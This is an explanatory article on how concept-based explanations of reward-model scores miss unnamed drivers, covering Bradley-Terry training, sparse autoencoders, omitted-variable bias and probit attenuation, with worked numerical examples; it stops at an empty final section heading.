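# What concept-based explanations of reward models leave out, and how to bound it

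## Reward models, concept explanations and unnamed drivers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, the reward. Developers train it to match recorded preferences, usually people's choices between two responses, and then use its scores to train a chatbot. The score comes with no explanation, so researchers build concept-based explanations, which list named attributes, such as length, politeness or refusal, and estimate how much each one moves the score. If something off the list also moves the score, the explanation misses it, and the estimates for the listed attributes may be wrong too. Economists call this the problem of omitted variables and face it when, for example, they estimate how much a year of schooling adds to wages without a measure of ability. Much of their work on the problem applies to reward models,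 with some changes.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Developers usually remove the output layer that predicts the next word and attach one that produces a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers then train the model on comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. This is much easier than writing an ideal answer.

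The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the choices to the scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance that the annotator picks A, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. A pair ranked correctly by 3 points adds about 0.05 to the loss, while one ranked wrongly by 3 points adds about 3.05, so mistakes account for most of the loss.

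The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and a score means nothing by itself. Margins are not comparable across models either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average bias of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, and attributes the gap to arbitrary scales. An auditor comparing models therefore needs a unitless measure, such as a share of variation.

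These preferences matter because the developer next trains the chatbot to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The chatbot then tends to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including things that nobody meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal that it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Its audit compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal scored the outputs containing either word higher. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, the habit also grew in samples without the Nerdy prompt.

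### Explaining the scores with concepts

A concept-based explanation takes three steps.

The researcher first chooses a concept vocabulary, the list of named attributes that the explanation may use. People can write the list by hand, but recent methods generate it. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, give a language model batches of response pairs, ask it why one response might have won, and merge duplicate suggestions. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, turn each response into an embedding (a long vector that encodes its content). They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two embeddings into 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model then uses five pairs with high values of a feature to write a short description of it.

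Each pair of responses then gets a concept score, which Calderon and colleagues compute in two ways. In the first, a language model assigns +1 if the first response shows the concept more, −1 if the second does, and 0 if both show it equally. In the second, the model rates each response on the concept from 1 to 7, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

The last step is a regression, which fits a weighted sum of the concept scores to the margins:

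margin = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + remainder.

Each c is a concept score, and each w is a regression coefficient, here called a concept weight. A concept weight estimates how much the margin changes when that concept's score rises by one unit and the other listed concept scores stay the same. The standard method, least squares, finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. R², which measures fit, is 1 minus the ratio of that sum to the sum of squared deviations of the margins from their average. It is 0 when the concepts predict no better than the average would, and 1 when they predict every margin exactly.

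Some explanations predict which response wins but not by what margin. They use logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through σ, so a one-unit rise in a concept multiplies the odds of winning by e^w. Both research groups use this method. It is the only option for human labels, because the annotator records only a choice. With a reward model, the auditor can regress the margin directly and so keep the information about how far apart the two responses were.

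Readers can easily over-interpret a concept weight. Movva and colleagues find that responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, have a win rate 14 points lower when they express uncertainty or deflect, controlling only for length. They note that their features may merely correlate with the annotators' choices. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *RewardExplainer* that concept lists fixed in advance can be too coarse and can miss preferences outside the list.

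### What counts as an unnamed driver

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a set of concepts complete if the concept scores are a sufficient statistic for the model's output, which means the output can be predicted as well from the scores as from the whole input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) expresses the failure of this condition as p(y|c) ≠ p(y|c, x), where the outcome y still depends on the input x after the concepts c are known. When that happens, according to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), the model is probably using information that the concepts do not capture.

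An unnamed driver is a piece of that information. It is a property of the text, meaning the prompt or the response, that affects the reward and cannot be computed from error-free scores of the concepts in the vocabulary. The number of semicolons cannot be computed from a politeness score, but it is not a driver if it has no effect on the reward. The square of the length may affect the reward, but it is not unnamed if length is in the vocabulary, because it can be computed from length. A property that affects the reward can be an unnamed driver even if it correlates with a listed concept. If length predicts the property correctly in nine texts out of ten, the property still qualifies because the prediction fails in the tenth.

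Suppose an auditor's vocabulary contains length, politeness and source-citing, and the reward model also gives higher scores to a confident register, that is, to flat assertion where another writer would hedge. Let the true margin be

margin = 0.7 L + 0.1 P + 0.5 S + 0.5 C,

where L, P, S and C are the differences between two responses in length, politeness, source-citing and confidence, each in units of its own standard deviation across the auditor's pairs. If the four vary independently, the variance of the margin is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. The three named concepts account for 0.75 of it, so R² is 0.75 and a quarter is left as the remainder. The named weights come out right in this case. Real text is less obliging, since hedging takes extra words, and once confidence correlates with a named concept, that concept's weight absorbs part of the effect.

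Confidence meets the definition, as two comparisons show. The first is between "The bridge certainly opened in 1932" and "The bridge probably opened in 1932". The sentences have the same number of words, are equally polite and cite no source, so L, P and S are all zero, but the margin is positive because C is positive. The second comparison is between the "certainly" sentence and an exact copy of itself. L, P and S are again zero, and so is the margin. No formula that uses only L, P and S can give two different margins for the same three scores.

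The example is invented, but reward models do show this preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and scored them with five current reward models. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were direct. When the correct answer began with the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge also makes the answer longer, and several of these models penalise wordiness, so length could account for some of the drop. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a cleaner comparison, in which otherwise identical responses scored higher when they ended with a higher numerical confidence.

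A low R² does not prove that an unnamed driver exists, because other things also lower it. If the outcome is a human choice, some of the variation is noise that no property of the text explains, since people given the same pair twice do not always choose the same way.

Errors in scoring a named concept also leave variation unexplained. A language model that rates sarcastic thanks as polite will obscure the effect of politeness, and a three-valued scale can give slightly politer and much politer responses the same score. Measuring politeness better would reduce these errors without changing the vocabulary. Such errors may be large. Movva and colleagues check each feature's description by correlating the feature with a language model's annotations on 300 pairs, and they keep descriptions with a statistically significant correlation. With a correction for 32 features, a correlation of roughly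 0.18 is enough to pass.

A linear regression can also understate how much the named concepts explain when their relation to the reward isn't linear. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the reward of an ordinary reward model stops rising steeply with length after about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A straight line misses this bend, which lowers R² even though the bend depends only on length. Interactions between named concepts can lower R² more. The 2019 paper on completeness uses an output that is the exclusive-or of independent yes-or-no concepts; with two concepts, the output is 1 when exactly one of them is present. A linear regression on the two gives weights of zero and an R² of zero, although together they determine the output completely. A more flexible model of the same scores recovers the output fully.

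A concept on the list can also interact with something that isn't on it. If politeness counts for more when the user is grieving, and nobody scored the topic of the prompt, then the topic is an unnamed driver even though politeness is on the list. Calderon and colleagues partly account for such interactions by letting each concept's weight differ between domains.

Some unnamed drivers are also harder to name than others. The confident register is easy to name. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, has a category for this preference, but the auditor in the example left it out. Goblins are a little harder. The word exists, but few people would think to list it.

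Other drivers may have no short name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines form concepts for which people have no word. They grant that a description in ordinary language may always be possible, though it could be long and cumbersome. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) report a related experiment in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. Asking the language model Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened a second model's answers. This is only weak evidence of unnamed drivers in reward models, because these models write text rather than score it and brevity already has a name. Fein and colleagues' finding is more relevant, because their reward models raised or lowered scores according to how closely a response resembled the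 writing style of particular language models. Software can measure that resemblance, but the style is hard to describe in a few words. An auditor can remove a driver like confidence from the remainder by adding a word to the list, but there may be no word to add for a driver like this one.

### How the case differs from ordinary econometrics

Everything a reward model responds to is in its input text, so an omitted variable is present in the auditor's data, but unlabeled. An economist who studies wages, by contrast, may have no record of ability in the data.

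A scalar reward model also returns the same score for the same text. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports accuracies for image-scoring reward models without an error analysis because one pass over fixed inputs has no run-to-run variance. Noise in the human labels affects a reward model's parameters, but those parameters are fixed after training. The margins are therefore not random, and the remainder consists entirely of unnamed drivers, scoring error and shapes that the regression missed. Concept weights still have standard errors because chance affects which pairs the auditor chooses. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), however, measured shifts in language models' output probabilities between batch sizes and types of processor, and a reward model's scores may shift slightly in the same way on the same hardware. Scoring the pairs twice will show how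 large these shifts are.

Finally, the auditor can query the model with any text. They can swap "probably" for "certainly" and see the new score within seconds, whereas an economist cannot give the same person two more years of school and look at the wage again.

Some sources of preferences lack these properties. *RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which return a number directly, and generative ones, which write out a judgement. Generative judges usually sample their words at random, so a verdict can change between runs. *OSReward* (2026) found that rerunning the same judge on the same input, with randomness set to a moderate level, flipped 6–9% of verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put 29 comparisons to two OpenAI models 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. That figure overstates the inconsistency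 due to chance alone, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs and one of the judges favoured whichever came first. The pairs were also deliberately close. Setting the randomness to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. An auditor can still query such a judge freely and average many runs to get a stable target for the regression.

Human labels are harder to explain from the text, because it doesn't contain an annotator's beliefs or mood, and few annotators will rate a thousand edited versions of one answer. People also disagree in lasting ways. In one dataset where annotators on the whole preferred bulleted lists, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. In a regression on the pooled labels, that disagreement is part of the remainder, and no property of the responses will account for it.

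## How much of the preferences concept lists account for

Several research groups have measured how well a list of concepts predicts which response is preferred. Most of their headline figures are for predicting human choices, and a list that predicts those well can still miss much of what affects a reward model's scores.

### Where the concepts come from

Researchers can write the list themselves. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) chose 19 features for HH-RLHF. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, are qualities the dataset is supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, are features a reward model might learn by accident. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each feature as present or absent in each text, then regressed the reward on these marks with a separate constant for each prompt. Since every prompt has two responses, this amounts to regressing the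 reward margin on the differences in features.

The group calls the resulting concept weights "feature imprints". In a small open-source reward model, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to 2.09 after it. The trained model therefore scored a harmless text 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

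An imprint doesn't measure how much of the variation in rewards the 19 features account for together, so a list can have several large imprints and a low R². Revel and colleagues also dropped any feature that the others predicted with an R² above 0.8, which is standard practice because near-duplicates make weights unstable. But the other features leave up to a fifth of the variation in such a feature unexplained, and if the reward depends on that part, dropping the feature leaves a driver of the reward unnamed.

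Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to propose concepts, and it produced 624 distinct ones, 75 of which came up in at least half of their eight domains. A list this long can still be narrow. In early trials the model kept proposing the same general concepts, such as helpfulness, so for half of the batches the researchers listed ten of these and asked for different ones. When they replaced the human choices with those of another Gemini model, the vast majority of the concepts stayed the same. They suspect that the proposals depended mostly on the content of the responses and little on which response was chosen.

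A sparse autoencoder finds features before anyone names them. Its input is a vector x, such as a text embedding or the activations inside a language model. An encoder computes a value for each of many features, keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the input by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

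Here z holds the feature values, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the two matrices and the offset b to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂. *Position* (2025) justifies the limit K on the grounds that a dataset may span many concepts while a single text contains only a few.

Movva and colleagues encode differences between responses, so the sign of a feature shows which response has more of it. They tried between 16 and 128 features and found that using more than 32 did not improve prediction, though it did yield more concepts. On one dataset, 72 of 128 features were distinct and well described, compared with 24 of 32. Many features never get a usable description. On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 features had a description that passed the significance test, and 18.0 passed without duplicating another feature.

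The same group compared its features with the output of Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model proposes the principles behind people's choices. For each of five datasets, they put the top ten from each method into one regression. Of the 50 autoencoder features, 34 had significant weights, as did 21 of the 50 proposed principles, so each list contained predictors that the other lacked. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, the strongest preference was against refusals, which had a win rate 31 points lower. None of the proposed principles captured this preference or the one for headings and bullet points, which were associated with a win rate 19 points higher.

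### How well the lists predict human choices

The seven datasets are LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. This filtering makes the test easier for the concepts.

They measure prediction by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one pair that response A won and one that response B won. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance in the pair that A did win. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. As an estimate of the best achievable score, the group fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. An eight-billion-parameter version did hardly any better.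 They also fitted a logistic regression to the full embeddings, which have 1,536 dimensions. Results for five of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Features' share of reward model's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
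| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The group's reported 67% is the average of the five percentages. Dividing the mean gains instead, 0.172 by 0.266, gives 65%. The group also reports that the features achieve 84% of the embeddings' gain, which is again an average of five ratios; dividing the mean gains gives 85%. The choice of average matters much less than the spread between datasets, from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF.

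About two-thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model is already present in the full embeddings, which have an AUC of 0.703 compared with the reward model's 0.766. Movva and colleagues suggest that some of the missing information depends on the prompt. On HH-RLHF, adding interactions between prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model.

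The 67% also comes from a regression on the autoencoder's feature values, and the features' descriptions may account for less. A language model's annotations based on the descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the feature values, or 11% of shared variance, so a regression on the annotations would probably predict less well. The descriptions do contain real information, though. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

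Calderon and colleagues predict human choices from scores for the named concepts. Their hierarchical regression gives each concept a weight shared by all domains plus a correction for each domain, and it penalises non-zero weights so that most concepts drop out. It predicted 65.5% of human choices when the concept scores came from direct comparisons and 66.0% when they came from ratings. The best black-box alternative, a majority vote over eight Gemini 1.5 Flash prompts with ten worked examples each, also reached 66.0%, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 reached 65.8%. Named concepts matched every alternative in this test, but the fine-tuned models had at most 2,800 training pairs, and more data might have put them ahead.

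### The ceiling for people and the ceiling for reward models

Human choices are noisy, so even a complete explanation would not predict all of them. Suppose every pair in a dataset has a true margin of exactly 1 point in one direction or the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 73% of the time, so someone who knew every true margin would predict 73% of the choices correctly and have an AUC of 0.73.

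Nobody knows this ceiling for real data. A fine-tuned reward model gives only a lower estimate of it, and if someone trained a better one, the features' 67% share would fall even though the features hadn't changed. The 67% also doesn't measure how much of the reward model the features leave unexplained, because both the features and the model were used to predict the annotators' preferences.

A reward model can disagree with its annotators often. Revel and colleagues found that theirs scored the response people had rejected higher in 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs, even after training on that dataset. Label noise probably explains part of this. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the model ranked against it both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the model ranked in line with it both times. Whatever the cause, an explanation that reproduced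 every human label would be wrong about this reward model on about a quarter of the pairs.

A reward model's own scores are not random, so the ceiling for explaining them is 100%, for both choices and margins. Calderon and colleagues tested their regression on the choices of twelve "preference mechanisms": people, nine language-model judges (some of them the same model with different prompts) and two reward models, QRM and Skywork. With scores from direct comparisons, the regression reproduced between 78% and 85% of the judges' choices, but only 69.6% of QRM's and 69.7% of Skywork's. The two reward models make the same choice on 90.5% of the pairs, so their preferences have much in common that the regression misses. The 66% for human choices may well be closer to its ceiling than the 70% for reward models.

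It is unclear how much of the missing 30% comes from unnamed drivers. Scoring error must account for some of it. Six people who scored a sample of the concepts agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and Gemini's agreement with their majority was 0.33. The regression is also linear, so it would miss any nonlinear effects. In six of the eight domains, the researchers selected responses of similar length, so length, one of the easiest concepts to name, could explain little there.

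A further experiment tested whether the weights were useful. The researchers asked two language models to write responses that followed the four concepts with the largest weights in QRM's explanation. When QRM scored these against ordinary responses, the guided responses won 55.1% of the comparisons for one writer and 50.1% for the other, counting ties as half. Responses guided by four random concepts won 44.1% and 36.0%, so the weights carry information about QRM. But random concepts lowered QRM's scores, and the highest-weighted concepts did little more than offset this. Perhaps a response that follows a concept loses something else that QRM scores highly. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the responses guided by the highest-weighted concepts won 85.9% and 63.4%.

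Accuracy on choices also says little about margins. Suppose that the margins and an explanation's predictions follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation ρ, so that R² = ρ². They then pick the same winner with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

In the earlier example with the unlisted confident register, the R² of 0.75 gives ρ = 0.87 and agreement on 83% of the pairs. Agreement of 80% corresponds to an R² of 0.65. The 70% that the regression reached on QRM and Skywork would correspond to an R² of only about 0.34. This last conversion is rough, because the regression was fitted to choices and might have done better if fitted directly to margins.

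An explanation can identify the winner of every pair and still leave some of the variation in the margins unexplained. Suppose half the pairs have a margin of 1 point and half have a margin of 5, and the explanation always identifies the winner but has no information about the size of the margin. Its best prediction is 3 points every time. The average squared error is then 4, the variance of the margins is 13, and R² is 0.69. The unexplained 31% matters because a chatbot's training uses the size of the scores, so a response that scores 5 points higher can influence the chatbot more than one that scores 1 point higher. An auditor who can read the scores should therefore report R² on the margins as well as accuracy on the choices.

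### Exact accounting with access to activations

An auditor who can also see inside the reward model can split each margin into parts exactly. In most reward models the score is a linear readout of the last hidden state, the vector h that the final layer produces:

r = v·h + constant,

where v is a fixed vector and v·h is the sum of the products of their entries. Train a sparse autoencoder on h. Each hidden state then equals its reconstruction plus an error e:

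h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + e,

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i and zᵢ is its value. Substituting this into the readout and subtracting one response's score from the other's removes the constants and leaves

margin = Σ (v·dᵢ)Δzᵢ over labelled features + Σ (v·dᵢ)Δzᵢ over unlabelled features + v·Δe.

Δ is the difference between the two responses, and v·dᵢ is the number of points that one unit of feature i adds to the reward. A margin of 2.0 might consist of 1.1 points from labelled features, 0.5 from unlabelled ones and 0.4 from the autoencoder's error. The three terms always add up to the margin, and the auditor doesn't estimate any weights by regression.

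The equation holds for any autoencoder, even a bad one. If every feature value were zero, the last term would equal the whole margin. The auditor therefore needs to measure how large the second and third terms are over many pairs. Because the terms can correlate, their variances need not add up to the variance of the margin. The auditor can instead divide each term's covariance with the margin by the variance of the margin. These shares sum to 1, but a share is negative if its term tends to offset the others.

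Published explanations tend to show only part of this sum. *SAFER* (2025) trains an autoencoder on a reward model's activations and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. The remaining features would belong in the second term of a full account of the score. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear readout to build a "scorecard" of feature contributions. It adds a penalty on (v·e)² to the autoencoder's training, which is a sensible way to shrink the third term, but the scorecard covers only the reconstructed reward and omits the remaining error. The reward it decomposes is also an imitation, inferred by comparing a chatbot's responses before and after preference training. The imitation's correlation with the true reward averaged 0.885 over five reward models, so about 22% of the variance was missing before the decomposition.

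Autoencoders are often reported to explain a large share of activation variance, but that share can be a poor guide to v·e. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a few very large values can put up to 99.9% of a language model's activation variance along a single direction, which autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share p of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − p) times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the readout vector v lies mostly outside that direction, the error could make up a large part of the margin.

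These measurements come from ordinary language models, mostly at middle layers. In one of them, Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounted for much less of the variance at the final layer, so a reward model's last hidden state may be less affected. An auditor can find out by computing v·Δe for each pair.

Concept lists also vary randomly between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Two auditors could therefore examine the same model with the same data and publish different lists. Delisle and Tan largely fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The fix did less to reduce the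 error outside the dominant direction, which fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

The error may contain concepts too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tests how well a linear function of the activations predicts an autoencoder's error, on the hypothesis that much of the error consists of ordinary features the autoencoder failed to learn. If the hypothesis is right, the third term includes unnamed features that affect preferences, which a better autoencoder could move into the first two terms.

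*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early attempt to explain a real preference model, left some of the model's scoring unexplained. It used autoencoders for six layers of a seven-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, with about 32,000 features per layer. Removing a feature for "I don't know" from one response raised its reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The model also gave very low scores to responses containing web addresses, but removing the five most important address features did not close the gap with other responses. Features for "You're right" and "I stand corrected" raised the reward, and removing them reversed only part of the increase.

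These experiments used intermediate layers, where the exact equation doesn't apply because later layers transform the activations nonlinearly. They measured effects by deleting features and rerunning the rest of the model. Autoencoders on the later layers reconstructed activations less accurately and had features that were harder to interpret. This is inconvenient for an auditor, because the exact equation needs the last hidden state.

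*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a different kind of reward model that avoids the error term. SARM has a trained encoder halfway through a language model, with the later layers removed, and its reward is a weighted sum of the feature values alone. The decoder is not used to compute the reward, so its error cannot affect the score. This did not make the model less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with more parameters. But SARM replaces a reward model and cannot explain one that a developer already uses.

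The term for unlabelled features remains. SARM has sixteen times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues could label only some of them, because many were rarely active and they had limited text to label from. The labelled features are not always clear either. Feature 60427, which raises the reward, is labelled "Ethical considerations", but one of the three passages given to illustrate it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

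## How an unnamed driver distorts the weights on named concepts

An auditor who cannot see inside a reward model has to estimate concept weights by regression. When an unnamed driver correlates with a named concept, simple algebra gives the size of the resulting error.

### The bias formula

Suppose an auditor lists only source-citing, with concept score c, and the reward model also rewards a confident register, u. As before, each is a difference between two responses. The long regression would include both:

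margin = βc + γu + e.

Here β is the weight on source-citing, γ is the effect of confidence, and e is what remains, which least squares makes uncorrelated with c and u. The auditor has no scores for u and can run only the short regression of the margin on c. To see what it returns, regress the driver on the concept:

u = δc + v.

The slope δ is the average rise in confidence that goes with one more unit of source-citing, and v is uncorrelated with c. (Neither equation needs a constant if the order of the two responses is random.) Substituting the second equation into the first gives

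margin = (β + γδ)c + (γv + e).

Nothing in the second bracket correlates with c, so the short regression's coefficient is β + γδ. The omitted variable bias is therefore γδ, the driver's effect times the slope of the driver on the concept. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the same formula with the slope written as Cov(c, u)/Var(c). Statisticians call it Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper. Zhang and Ding (2022) make clear in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* that the formula relates least-squares coefficients to each other and holds even if the true relationship isn't linear.

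Suppose the true weight on source-citing is 0.2, the effect of confidence is 1.0, and the slope of confidence on source-citing is 0.5. An auditor who leaves confidence out of the report will give source-citing a weight of 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is three and a half times the true weight.

The reported weight can also have the wrong sign. If the reward model slightly penalizes citations, with a true weight of −0.2, the auditor reports −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3. A developer who read this would expect adding a citation to raise a response's score, but adding a citation and changing nothing else would lower it.

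Collecting more pairs doesn't remove the bias, because the standard error shrinks around the wrong number. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this with networks trained on synthetic images. When the networks had no measure of a confounder, their estimates stayed biased no matter how large the training set was, and a stronger confounder made the bias larger.

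An unnamed driver biases a concept's weight much only if it is related to both the reward and the concept, because the bias is the product of those two relationships. *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits* (Hosman, Hansen and Holland, 2010) shows this with data on 5,735 critically ill patients, estimating how much a heart-monitoring procedure lengthens hospital stays. With all the controls included, the coefficient is 0.112, or about 12% longer. Leaving out whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order raises it to 0.143, or about 15%, although the order adds only three percentage points to R². A measure of blood oxygen was more than twice as strongly related as the order to who received the procedure, but it barely predicted length of stay, and leaving it out raised the coefficient only to 0.122.

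### Several concepts, and good predictions from wrong weights

With several named concepts, the bias in each weight is still γ times a slope, but the slope is that concept's coefficient when the driver is regressed on all the named concepts together. A concept's weight can therefore be biased even if the concept is uncorrelated with the driver.

Suppose the auditor's list also includes length, and every variable has a variance of 1. Length correlates 0.6 with source-citing and 0 with confidence, and source-citing still correlates 0.5 with confidence. Regressing confidence on both concepts gives a slope of 0.78 for source-citing and −0.47 for length, so among responses that cite equally, the longer ones are less confident. With a driver effect of 1.0, the reported weight on length is therefore 0.47 too low, although an auditor who looked only at pairwise correlations would have expected no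 bias. Conversely, if length correlated 0.3 with confidence only because both correlate with source-citing, its weight would have no bias.

A good fit is little evidence that the reported weight is accurate. In the single-concept example, if the variances stay at 1 and the correlation between source-citing and confidence rises to 0.95, the reported weight is 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.15, nearly six times the true weight, and R² is 0.93. With a true weight of −0.2, the auditor reports +0.75 and still gets an R² of 0.85. Source-citing predicts the margin well because it is highly correlated with confidence, and a higher correlation improves the prediction while making the reported weight less accurate.

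The predictions fail when the correlation changes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this on reward models themselves. They generated preference labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. The models saw only the texts and labels. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy was similar for models trained at a correlation of 0 (69.3%) and 0.9 (67.6%). On pairs where the two qualities were negatively correlated, accuracy was 64.5% for the models trained at 0 and 57.8% for those trained at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63.

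### Why logistic regression is worse

In a least-squares regression on margins, an unnamed driver that is unrelated to every named concept has a slope of zero and causes no bias, but it still changes the weights in a logistic regression on choices.

The algebra is easiest in the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a judge picks response A whenever βc + γu + ε is positive, where ε is random noise with a variance of 1. Let u be normally distributed with variance s² and independent of c. An auditor without scores for u sees γu + ε as noise, with variance 1 + γ²s². Probit always measures weights in units of the noise's standard deviation, so the chance of picking A, given c, is

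Φ(βc / √(1 + γ²s²)).

In probit regression, leaving out the driver shrinks the weight on a named concept by a factor of 1/√(1 + γ²s²), where γ is the driver's effect and s is its standard deviation. If γ and s are both 1, the factor is 0.71, and a true weight of 0.2 becomes 0.14. In logistic regression, the factor is approximately 1/√(1 + 0.35γ²s²) because logistic noise has a larger variance, so the same weight becomes 0.17. If γ is 3 and s is still 1, the logistic factor falls to 0.49.

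A reward model's choices are a more extreme case because they have no noise term ε. The model scores A higher whenever βc + γu is positive, so the probit weight on c becomes β/(γs), the true weight divided by the standard deviation of γu. If a second auditor uses a longer vocabulary that halves this standard deviation, every shared weight doubles, even though both are explaining the same model and neither has made a mistake. If a vocabulary accounted for everything, the weights would grow without limit unless the fit included a penalty on their size.

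Weights for different judges are hard to compare for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues plot the weights of people, language-model judges and a reward model, QRM, side by side. However, their regression reproduces 80.0% of GPT-4o's choices and only 69.6% of QRM's. Under the normal approximation used earlier, GPT-4o's weights would be about 1.9 times as large as QRM's even if the two had the same relative preferences. The penalty in their regression would alter this figure.

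An unnamed driver that is independent of all the named concepts shrinks their weights by roughly the same factor, so the ratio of two weights from one regression remains meaningful. The average change in the probability of winning, which Movva and colleagues report, is also largely unaffected, because it averages over the driver instead of holding it fixed.

With a reward model, the auditor can avoid the problem by regressing the raw margin. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* proves a general version of this for additive models, including nonlinear ones. Under squared error, the bias vanishes exactly when the named variables do not predict the omitted effect, which is guaranteed if the named and omitted variables are independent. Regressing the raw margin does not remove the bias from unnamed drivers that correlate with the named concepts.

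### Concepts that the auditor named and then left out

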